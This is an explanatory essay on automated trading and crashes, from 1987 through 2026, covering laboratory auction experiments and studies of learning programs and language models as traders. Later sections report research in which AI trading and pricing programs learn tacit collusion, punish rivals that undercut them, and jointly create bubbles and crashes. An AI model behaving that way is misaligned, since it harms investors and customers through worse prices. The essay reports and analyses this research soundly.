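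On Monday 19 October, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many specialists could not open trading in their stocks. At 10:00, 95 stocks in the S&P 500 had still not traded, so the published index relied partly on old prices, while index futures had already dropped. Futures looked cheap to arbitrageurs, who sent orders to sell shares and then discovered that they had sold for much less than they expected. As stocks opened lower, the insurers' models prompted more sales. Shortly after 1:00, news broke that the chairman of the SEC had mentioned a possible trading halt, and traders who feared being locked in sold as well. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day, compared with 12.8% on its worst day in 1929.

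The official inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), concluded that the initial decline had set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. On the Monday, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Only 3% of US shares changed hands over the four days of the decline, but the total value of all US shares fell by about $1 trillion. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". The market could absorb a few investors' sales, but each insurer had adopted its strategy on the assumption that the market would always absorb its sales.

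In the official account, portfolio insurers sold futures, arbitrageurs passed the selling on to the stock market, and lower share prices made the insurers sell again. This *cascade theory* was perhaps the most widely held explanation when *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) appeared, but it was always disputed. Carlson quotes the acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, as saying that the trading records did not fit such a cascade. The Chicago exchange where the futures traded called portfolio insurance one of many sources of selling, though insurers made about 40% of futures sales by traders other than market makers.

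Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, who had helped to invent portfolio insurance, pointed out that the insurers' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the market's value, and asked how such small sales could lower prices by 20%. Richard Roll found in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) that share prices fell that month in all 23 countries he examined. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American product.

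*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) offers an explanation of how a small amount of selling can cause a large fall. Most investors do little research and learn from the price, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Suppose mechanical selling pushes the invented stock from 100 to 97. Investors who know the reason will buy. Those who don't may conclude that others have bad news, lower their estimate to 97 or less, and buy nothing or sell. The price then falls further, which triggers more mechanical selling. In Gennotte and Leland's model, insured assets worth 5% of the market can set off a fall of 30% if nobody else knows the insurers' plans, according to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*. The same article cites the economist Merton Miller's suggestion that buyers might have come forward sooner if the insurers had announced their sales in advance.

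The model shows that a small amount of mechanical selling could have caused a crash, but not that it did. Shiller's survey just after the crash fits the idea, since many investors told him they had reacted to falling prices more than to any particular news, which is feedback trading without computers. Portfolio insurance probably deepened the American fall, but Roll's comparison suggests that prices would have dropped a long way without it.

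### The quantitative funds, August 2007

Quantitative *market-neutral* funds use formulas to choose hundreds of shares. They buy those that look cheap and sell borrowed shares that look expensive, so that the effects of market-wide moves roughly cancel. On 7 and 8 August 2007, many of these funds lost heavily although the market barely moved. On 9 August the S&P 500 fell by nearly 3%, and most of them lost again. On 10 August much of the move reversed, but many funds had already cut their positions and missed some of the recovery.

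*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry lost 5% to 30% that month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns had followed a bell curve, not even one such move would be expected in the lifetime of the universe. The models were based on how the shares behaved on ordinary days and did not account for what would happen if the other funds sold.

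Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Suppose fund A owns the invented stock and has sold a rival company's stock short, and both trade at 100. When A closes its positions, its selling pushes the first down to 98 and its buying pushes the second up to 102. Fund B, whose formula chose the same pair, loses 4 without trading. If B has a rule that limits its losses, it closes its positions too, and fund C loses money, even though nobody's opinion of either company has changed.

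The funds kept their records secret, so Khandani and Lo tested the idea with a simple imitation. Each day their program bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold those that had done better. It lost money in the same week as the real funds. The program had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was failing, and Khandani and Lo attributed the difference partly to competition. As more money was invested in the same patterns, each became less profitable, so funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. A fund whose positions earn 2.5% a year instead of 10% has to hold four times as many to earn the same amount. The kind of competition that makes prices more accurate had also made the funds more fragile.

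Khandani and Lo (2008) returned to the question in a second paper, using records of actual trades. They found signs that funds had begun to sell in July. Selling surged on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30, and again on 6 August, from the opening until 1:00. From 8 August, market makers also seem to have withdrawn money, which made the losses worse. Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses speculative because all their evidence was indirect, but no other explanation fits as well with the losses, which were concentrated in similar funds and then partly reversed. They quote Matthew Rothman, an analyst at the bank Lehman Brothers, who described quantitative managers as "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

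### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

According to the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), share prices were already falling that afternoon because of worries about Greek debt, and bids for the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32, a single mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, made partly by hand and with attention to price, had taken more than five hours.

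The program was a form of feedback trading that responded to volume instead of price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it sold 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then passed those contracts around among themselves and volume rose to 30,000, it sold 2,700, although no new long-term buyer had appeared. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency firms traded 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all volume, and ended up holding about 200 more than before. The price dropped by 1.7%, and the remaining bids came to less than 1% of the morning's level.

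At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered, even though the program kept selling for about another six minutes.

A separate crisis then began in individual shares. Many market makers' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many withdrew. The only quotes left for some orders to buy or sell at any price were placeholders, which market makers had posted far from the market price to satisfy a duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some for a penny and some for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled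 these trades. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as the price fell on 6 May. The study used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, and compared that day with the three days before it. It defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts among those that traded constantly but held little. But these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, while one customer was trying to sell 75,000. Just before the pause, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier, as they usually would, and prices fell further. An earlier version of the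 study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), gave more weight to these sales and concluded that such trading had made the fall worse.

These firms had similar limits on what they would hold, and many market makers in shares had similar rules for when to stop. Each of those rules is sensible for a firm on its own. Premise 5 failed in a way the optimists had not considered, because the firms behaved alike even though they had no shared opinion about the value of the index.

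The cause is still in dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, including on 6 May. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and spoofing, but economists have doubted that his orders could have caused the crash. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer evidence that arbitrage broke down between the E-mini and SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, so the large seller had to rely on buyers in one market even though there were others elsewhere.

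### Knight Capital's faulty software

In late July 2012, the market maker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. On 1 August, old code on that server sent unintended orders for 45 minutes. Knight bought and sold 397 million shares in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it. Some prices moved by more than 10%. This was an operating failure at one firm, though regulators often discuss it alongside flash crashes. Other traders, both people and programs, took the other side of Knight's orders, and their variety limited the damage.

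### From August 2015 to January 2026

Crashes since then have shown that traders can have many different things in common. On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,100 points within minutes. Some exchange-traded funds fell by a third or more, although the shares they held had fallen much less. Many stocks opened late, as in 1987, and safety rules halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. The firms that normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings could not tell what those holdings were worth, or could not trade them, so they stayed out of the market.

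On 5 February 2018, a rule that anyone could look up made funds trade alike. Some funds let investors bet on the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect US shares to be. Suppose a fund worth 100 promises the opposite of each day's return on VIX futures, so it has sold futures worth 100. If the futures rise by 25%, the fund is worth 75 but owes 125, and it must buy back 50 before the day ends to reduce that to 75. A second fund worth 100 promises twice the daily return, so it holds futures worth 200. After the same rise, it is worth 150 and holds 250, but needs 300, so it must also buy 50. The two funds' customers have made opposite bets, but both funds buy into a rising market. The S&P 500 fell by 4.1% that day, the VIX more than doubled, and one large inverse product lost about 96% of its value.

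In August 2024, the link was the yen. Investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy assets elsewhere, and when the yen rose after the Bank of Japan increased its interest rate, their debts became more expensive to repay. The Nikkei index of Japanese shares fell by 12.4% on 5 August and gained 10.2% the next day. The VIX briefly passed 65 on 5 August before US markets opened, but it closed that day below 39. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that much of the jump came from wider gaps between the buying and selling prices quoted for options that hardly anyone was trading. The VIX is calculated from such quotes, so any fund that automatically cut its positions when the VIX rose was reacting partly to dealers' caution.

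Crypto exchanges have automated the margin call. When a customer's collateral runs low, a program sells it immediately, without first asking for more money. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened China with new tariffs, exchanges closed about $19 billion of borrowed positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass, and Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000. One token designed to be worth a dollar dropped to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance had valued customers' collateral at its own price, so the mispricing there triggered more sales. Binance later compensated customers.

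Silver's collapse on 30 January 2026 looks different. The price had more than doubled since the previous autumn, then fell by more than a quarter in one day after Trump named Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve, and it did not recover within hours. Programs surely carried out many of the sales, but a rush into silver with borrowed money ended in much the same way in March 1980, when traders still shouted orders to each other.

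### What trading pauses changed

After October 1987, exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that pause trading after a large fall, as Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* describes. US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. No market-wide breaker was triggered on 6 May 2010, when the thresholds were higher. Regulators then added five-minute pauses for any large stock that moved by 10% within five minutes, and later replaced them with price bands that move with the market.

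A pause gives buyers slower than the programs time to arrive, which lowers f. In the E-mini, a five-second pause was enough. A pause does less to prevent forced sales, because a fund that owes money still owes it when trading resumes. In March 2020 the 7% rule stopped trading on four days, and on two of them the index fell much further afterwards.

Pauses can also bring sales forward, since traders who expect a halt want to sell before it. The remark about a possible halt had that effect in 1987. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and a full stop at 7%. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show that volatility should rise steeply as prices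 approach such a threshold. The Chinese thresholds were unusually close together, so the episode is better evidence against that design than against pauses in general.

### How much of this needs computers?

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares five sudden market falls with the amounts people had sold. It starts from the idea that a market with more trading runs on a faster clock. If the index futures market runs 225 times as fast as the market for a typical stock, selling 5% of one day's futures volume is like selling 5% of the stock's volume every day for 225 days. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated the effect of large trades from about 400,000 orders in individual stocks and scaled it up. The conventional estimate in the table assumes that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%.

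| Event | Amount sold, as a share of an average day's volume | Conventional estimate of the fall | Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of 1929 | 265% | 1.4% | 46% | 25% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 67% | 0.6% | 17% | 32% |
| George Soros's sales, three days after the 1987 crash | 2.3% | 0.01% | 6% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 0.4% | 11% | 9% |
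| Flash crash of 2010 | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 5% |

Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, and by a factor of eight for 2010, but conventional estimates are far worse. They think the remaining errors come mainly from differences in the speed of selling. In 1929, lenders and brokers spread the sales over weeks, and prices fell about half as much as predicted. In the two cases with very fast selling, prices fell much further than predicted and recovered within minutes. Sales as large as the one in 2010 should occur several times a year, and most cause no crash because traders sell more slowly.

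The Soros case was also a flash crash, and it took place in the era of the trading floor. Flash crashes can therefore happen without computers, as the crash of 1929 did. Automation makes very fast selling easy, which is a reason to expect more short collapses but not necessarily more deep and lasting ones. The damage from a flash crash is also limited. On 6 May 2010 most shares had returned to sensible prices by 3:00 p.m., and the main losers were people whose orders happened to be carried out at the bottom. An investor who held on through the afternoon lost about 3%, mostly for reasons unrelated to the program.

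Studies of ordinary trading days are fairly reassuring. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used currency trades that a trading platform had labelled as coming from people or from computers. The computers' strategies seemed to be highly correlated, as pessimists feared, but prices became more efficient, and the correlation did not appear to harm the market on average. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when one share's price suddenly moved a long way, high-frequency traders usually traded against the move and so dampened it. When several shares moved this way at once, as they do in a crash, high-frequency traders added to the pressure.

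Varian's condition, that trading agents would cause little trouble unless they specialised heavily in one type, holds up well, but "type" needs a narrower meaning. Portfolio insurers held 2 or 3% of the market in 1987, so a count of traders would have shown plenty of variety. Stability depended on how many of those who would trade during a fall were going to sell, and how many were ready to buy. In 2007 the funds' formulas differed in detail, but their holdings overlapped. Varian's remedy was openness about mechanical orders, which also follows from Gennotte and Leland's model. The 2018 case shows a limit to this remedy, because the funds' daily purchases were predictable and other traders could buy ahead of them.

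### Programs that share an AI model

Language models could make traders more alike, since a few companies train most of the leading models on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that guessed at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them, which suggests that better models will not make their errors independent. But the questions had fixed answers and involved no trading.

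In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Traders take turns to buy or sell an asset of unknown value. Each receives a private hint and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The language models relied on their own hints more than the professionals had, though the researchers could induce them to herd by instructing them to maximise profit. The result is reassuring about imitation but provides little evidence about shared errors. Each trader in the experiment gets a separate hint, whereas a thousand funds that use one model to read the same company report receive something much closer to a single hint.

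The instructions a fund gives its model may matter as much as the model. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira put language models into a simulated market and told some to act as value investors, some to follow trends and some to make markets. They largely followed their instructions, whether or not doing so was profitable. The same model can therefore take both sides of a trade when given different instructions, but he warned that many users with similar instructions could end up making similar trades.

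In the autumn of 2025, a start-up called Nof1 ran a public contest in which six leading models from different companies each traded crypto futures with $10,000 of real money. All six received the same data and instructions. After about two and a half weeks, two had made money and four had lost between 30% and 63%, so they had clearly not made the same trades. Six accounts over one short period are weak evidence, and the contest did not test many copies of one model, which is the case that would worry a regulator most.

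Measuring that case in real markets would require knowing which model influenced which order. EU rules make investment firms record the algorithm responsible for a trading decision, but the code they record identifies the firm's own program. If two firms' programs sent the same news story to the same language model, the records would show two unrelated algorithms.

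## Machines that learn from each other: laboratory and simulated markets

Trading programs that differ in every detail can still produce a bad market, depending on how they respond to one another. Premise 6 assumes instead that profit-seeking machines will settle at the competitive equilibrium. This is hard to check on a real exchange, because nobody knows the competitive price of a share. In a laboratory the experimenters know it, because they set the most each buyer can pay and the least each seller can accept. Economists have run such experiments since the late 1950s, and for decades the results supported the optimistic forecasts.

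### Counting the gains from trade

Most of these experiments use a *continuous double auction*, the mechanism behind the invented stock's order book. Buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asks at any time, and a trade happens as soon as somebody accepts one. Vernon Smith, who later won a Nobel prize for this work, gave each buyer a secret limit, the most they could pay, and each seller a secret cost, the least they could accept. Traders kept the difference between the trade price and their limit or cost.

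Suppose three buyers have limits of 130, 110 and 90, and three sellers have costs of 70, 90 and 110. At a price of 100, two buyers and two sellers want to trade, so the market balances. *Allocative efficiency* is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Trades | Total gain | Efficiency | Typical distance of prices from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 buys from 70 and 110 buys from 90, both at 100 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
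| The same pairs trade at 75 and 105 | 80 | 100% | 18% |
| 130 buys from 110 at 120, 110 from 90 at 100, 90 from 70 at 80 | 60 | 75% | 16% |

In the second row, the right people traded, so efficiency is perfect even though prices were far from equilibrium. High efficiency in the results that follow therefore doesn't show that prices were accurate. A single trader's score can also exceed 100%. The buyer who paid 75 gained 55, compared with 30 at the equilibrium price, and the extra 25 came at the seller's expense.

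Smith's students reached almost 100% efficiency after a couple of rounds, although there were few of them and none knew the others' limits. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, then replaced the people with programs that made random bids and offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. Efficiency still came close to 100%, and they concluded that it comes largely from the auction's rules. A buyer with a limit of 130 can make higher random bids than one with a limit of 90, so the buyers who gain most tend to win the trades.

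This result seemed to support premise 6, since clever programs should do at least as well as ones with no intelligence, but it holds only under narrow conditions. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random bidders reach the equilibrium *price* only when supply and demand have particular shapes. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* showed that avoiding losses is not enough to make a market efficient if random traders do not keep drawing new prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that the argument also depends on traders' errors being independent, so rules that work well with random traders may work badly when many traders make the same mistake.

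### Six people and six programs

Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM reported the first double auction to include both people and programs in *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (2001). Six people traded against six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. The programs acted once a second in most sessions and every five seconds in a few, so that they would not trade before people could act.

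The team tested two designs. One, called ZIP, adjusts its profit margin in response to other trades. The other uses recent bids and offers to estimate how likely sellers are to accept each price, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose it can pay at most 130. If sellers accept a bid of 100 half the time and a bid of 110 nine times out of ten, the expected gains are 0.5 × 30 = 15 and 0.9 × 20 = 18, so it bids 110.

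Both program designs consistently gained significantly more than the people did. This surprised the researchers, because people and programs had each come close to perfect efficiency when trading among themselves, and nobody can make extra gains at the equilibrium price. But trading in the mixed market stayed far from equilibrium and was less efficient than trading among only people or only programs. The IBM team expected machine superiority to have an impact "measured in billions of dollars annually".

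The result counts against premise 6. Each population could find the equilibrium alone, but mixing them unexpectedly caused trouble. Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt later found that just telling people that programs were present changed how the market behaved.

### When people won

No one repeated IBM's design for ten years. De Luca and Cliff, in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* (2011), ran nine half-hour sessions with the same numbers of people and programs. The programs earned about 20% more than the people on average. The best design, called Adaptive Aggressive, scored 108% against the people's 87%, while the market as a whole stayed at about 98%. Much of the programs' advantage was therefore money taken from people who traded at bad prices.

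All these sessions gave traders a fresh supply of units at the start of each round. For a British government review, Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems* (2011), the Bristol group instead let orders arrive gradually, as they do for a real broker. The programs lost their lead, and people outperformed them.

Two mundane design details explained the result. The programs accepted the best available price whenever the gap between bid and ask fell below 15%, although their inventor had intended 1%. They could also work on only one order at a time, whereas people kept several open. In *Why Robots Failed* (2015), De Luca varied both features in 24 ten-minute sessions in Madrid, six for each combination.

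| Programs' set-up | Programs' profit compared with people's | Market efficiency | Typical distance of prices from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order at a time, 15% gap | −18.4% | 77.3% | 6.4% |
| One order at a time, 1% gap | +3.4% | 78.0% | 17.3% |
| Several orders, 15% gap | −1.8% | 78.5% | 12.7% |
| Several orders, 1% gap | +3.6% | 81.8% | 9.3% |

Two settings that no economic theory mentions determined who won. The market where the programs did worst also had the prices closest to equilibrium. De Luca suspected that impatient programs, which accepted almost any reasonable offer, had steadied the price at their own expense. Premise 6 requires profit-seeking and accurate prices to go together, and here they did not.

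### Slowing the programs down

The same programs led to a better-known result about speed. *Too Fast Too Furious* (Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, 2012) compared programs that acted every tenth of a second with programs that acted every ten seconds. There were three fast sessions and four slow ones, each with six people and six programs.

| Efficiency | Fast programs (0.1 seconds) | Slow programs (10 seconds) |
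|---|---|---|
| Programs | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| People | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Whole market | 93.6% | 96.0% |

Slowing the programs hardly affected their own results but helped the people a lot, and prices also settled closer to equilibrium. Cartlidge and colleagues guessed that people could follow slow programs and take them into account, but found fast ones confusing or didn't notice them.

This finding needs a large correction because the programs still had the 15% setting. With the setting at 1%, 23 further sessions in March 2012 showed no effect of speed, and market efficiency was 98% whether the programs acted every 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018) attributes the earlier result mainly to the bug. However, the bug did damage only at high speed, and only to people. A 2016 pilot study in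 Ningbo, China, found a similar pattern with programs that could trade at a loss. The market settled when they acted every ten seconds but not when they acted every tenth of a second.

More modestly, it seems that fast programs that work properly need not harm a market, but that at high speed people can no longer absorb the effects of a faulty program. In the 2012 sessions, the fastest programs also traded with each other more often than chance would predict, so they and the people were partly trading in separate markets.

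These experiments have an advantage over the history of any exchange, since the researchers changed one thing, knew the right price and could run the session again. But each trader had a fixed role as buyer or seller, and a card or screen stated what every unit was worth, so traders never had to estimate the value of a company. Nobody could buy in order to resell, so nobody could start a bubble. The sessions therefore test only bargaining, which is the easier part of a financial market's job. They also provide little evidence about actual proposals to slow trading. The US exchange IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable, and even the *fast* programs in Bristol waited nearly 300 times as long.

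### Learning to hold back

The Bristol programs adjusted their prices to the market but did not learn, over thousands of rounds, how their own trades affected the other programs' behavior. Programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error with a numerical reward, can learn this. IBM's price-war simulations of 1998 did not settle whether learning sellers could reach a cartel's price without any agreement. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that they could. In their simulated retail market, programs learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival that undercut them.

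Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied the same question in financial markets. A simplified example illustrates what traders could gain by colluding. Two traders know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and each 100 shares they buy raises the price by 1.

| | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | 106.67 | 1,111 |
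| Both hold back | 250 | 105.00 | 1,250 |
| One cheats | 375 and 250 | 106.25 | 1,406 and 938 |

Both traders earn more if both buy less, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Their restraint leaves the price further from 110. Ten competing traders would have pushed it to about 109.

In Dou and colleagues' simulations, a few programs play a similar game over and over, with a new asset each round. They know the asset's value. They trade alongside noise traders, a market maker who sets the price, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news. The programs use *Q-learning*. Each keeps a table that estimates, for every situation and every order size, the profit to expect now and later. After each round it corrects one entry:

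new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α is how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ is how much weight the program gives later profits. If α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, the old estimate is 10, the profit is 2 and the best next estimate is 10, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.95 × 10) = 10.15. The program usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses one at random, which it does less often as training goes on. It has no model of its rivals and cannot communicate with them.

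The programs still ended up trading less on their information than competitors would, and earning higher profits. When noise traders were few and the investors who ignore news were many, they did this by watching the price for signs of cheating. In the example, a price of 105 shows that both traders held back, and 106.25 suggests that somebody cheated. If both then compete for a while, each earns 139 less per round than by holding back. The cheat gained only 156, so two rounds of this punishment make cheating unprofitable.

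The programs learn this behavior by trial and error, without calculating it. Early in training, large orders are profitable because the other programs are still acting at random. Once all of them place large orders, profits fall to the competitive level. In occasional random trials, small orders then earn more after a round with only a moderate price move, because the others are also trading little at such times. The programs gradually shift to small orders after moderate moves and return to large ones after big moves, which works as a punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

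It breaks down when noise traders move the price so much that 105 and 106.25 look the same. The programs then held back for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose large orders earn 11 on average and small ones 10, but luck adds 20 to the result of a large order or subtracts 20 from it. With α at 0.2 and later profits ignored, one unlucky round, with a loss of 9, cuts the estimate for large orders from 11 to 7, and the program stops placing them. One lucky round, with a profit of 31, raises the estimate to 15, so the program places more large orders, and their ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Because only the overestimates get corrected, all the programs become too cautious, and they all profit from their shared caution.

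However the restraint arose, higher profits for the programs went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. Liquidity probably falls because restrained traders buy fewer shares on the same news, so each share they buy is a stronger signal and moves the price further. Investors who ignore news bear most of the cost when the programs use the price to detect aggressive trading, while noise traders bear most of it when the restraint results from bad luck.

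This complicates the optimists' overall argument. Under premise 3, noise traders should lose money and leave. In these simulations, less noise weakens the restraint that comes from bad luck but strengthens the restraint that depends on prices being easy to interpret. More competitors do help, because both kinds of restraint weaken as the number of informed programs grows.

### How much of this would happen on an exchange

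In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He has a point, and Calvano and colleagues' own terminology might also exclude restraint that comes from bad luck. The word hardly matters for premise 6, because the price differs from the competitive price either way, but it matters a great deal to regulators, who look for communication or shared intent when they apply antitrust law.

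Training time is a more serious problem. Programs of this type can need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop in Barcelona, doubted that trading firms train programs for so long, that conditions stay the same while they do, and that there are enough observations to learn from. At one round a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 2,000 years, and at one a second, about a month of trading. The objection is therefore much stronger for a fund that holds shares for weeks than for a high-frequency firm, though even a month is long enough for the number of rivals or the amount of noise to change.

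The simulations also gave every program the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues described this as helpful but not necessary. They argued that no firm would want a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would vanish.

That is hard to believe, because a firm with a better program would profit until the others caught up, and the same incentive was enough to drive the race for speed. Dou and colleagues present their study as a qualitative proof of concept. It shows that restraint can arise without an agreement, but it doesn't estimate how much that restraint costs investors.

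### Market makers that do not undercut

Competition between market makers is supposed to push the spread down to their costs. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo tested this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* by letting Q-learning programs quote prices to customers who might be better informed. The programs learned to protect against informed customers, much as theory predicts, but kept their prices above the competitive level. The mark-up shrank as more programs competed. Yang groups this result with Dou and colleagues' because in both cases the programs avoided choices with volatile payoffs, such as undercutting a rival.

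Rama Cont and Wei Xiong found the same tendency in 2024 with a more powerful learning method, according to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024). Their competing market makers settled on spreads above the competitive benchmark.

People have done this too. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Investigators had recordings of the dealers' telephone calls, but learning programs would make no such calls.

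Spreads in real markets fell sharply as programs took over market making, so any mark-up from learning has so far been small compared with the savings. But most of that fall happened before reinforcement learning was common in trading, and it is weak evidence about what market makers that learn from each other will charge.

### Language models as traders

Language models weaken the objection about training time because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed that models setting prices for competing sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions changed how high the prices went. The models were setting prices for shops rather than trading on an exchange, and the sellers could see each other's prices clearly. In a financial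 market, noise traders make competitors' behavior harder to see.

Besides holding back, trading programs that plan ahead may learn to steer prices to their advantage. Goldstein (2026), speaking at the European Central Bank's annual forum, described a second study with Dou and Ji in which programs did this. They bought aggressively together, creating a bubble, and then sold together, ending it in something like a crash.

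Bubbles appeared in laboratory markets before learning programs did. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people resell an asset, which Smith's earlier auctions had not allowed. In a typical session, the asset paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 rounds and then expired, so it was worth $3.60 at the start and 24 cents before the last payment. Although everyone knew the odds, prices rose above that value and then crashed in 14 of 22 sessions. The auction rules that had worked well for Smith in the 1960s did not prevent bubbles once traders could bet on each other's future bids.

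Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a market of this kind. In some sessions every trader was a copy of one model, and in others different models traded against each other. The models mostly priced the asset near its fundamental value and produced only muted bubbles. Their strategies varied less than people's.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its asset was worth 14, which is what an asset paying an average of 0.70 a round would be worth if cash earned 5%. In both settings, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it commonly does with human traders. Lopez-Lira's simulated market of language models also produced bubbles.

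The disagreement could come from differences in the models or in their instructions, and the instructions seem the more likely cause. In the Federal Reserve experiment, too, changing the instructions could make the models herd. Results from an experiment with one set of instructions may therefore reflect those instructions as much as the model.

Henning and colleagues' result is the best laboratory evidence that AI traders could price assets better than people, but their asset was easy to value. A model that knows the average payment and the interest rate can find the value by dividing one by the other, as textbooks explain. Nobody can value a real company that way. Traders with similar strategies keep the price steady when their shared estimate is right, but few of them will trade against it if it is wrong.

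## What the record teaches about forecasting the effects of advanced AI

The optimists of the 1990s were right that computers would make trading fast and cheap. Their mistakes were mostly about what would happen once every trader had computers. An *equilibrium effect* is the effect a change has after everyone has adjusted to it, as opposed to its effect on one user while others stay the same.

An AI tool can have very different effects when one person uses it and when everyone does. Suppose 1,000 people want 100 jobs, everybody applies for five, and each employer picks at random from the 50 applications it receives. Each person has about a 10% chance of a job. If one of them has an AI program write 50 applications, that person's chance rises to about 64%. If all of them do it, every employer receives 500 applications, the chance drops back to about 10%, and employers have ten times as much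 to read. A test of the program on one applicant would detect only the rise to 64%. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, cites a newspaper report that AI-written résumés are already overwhelming employers.

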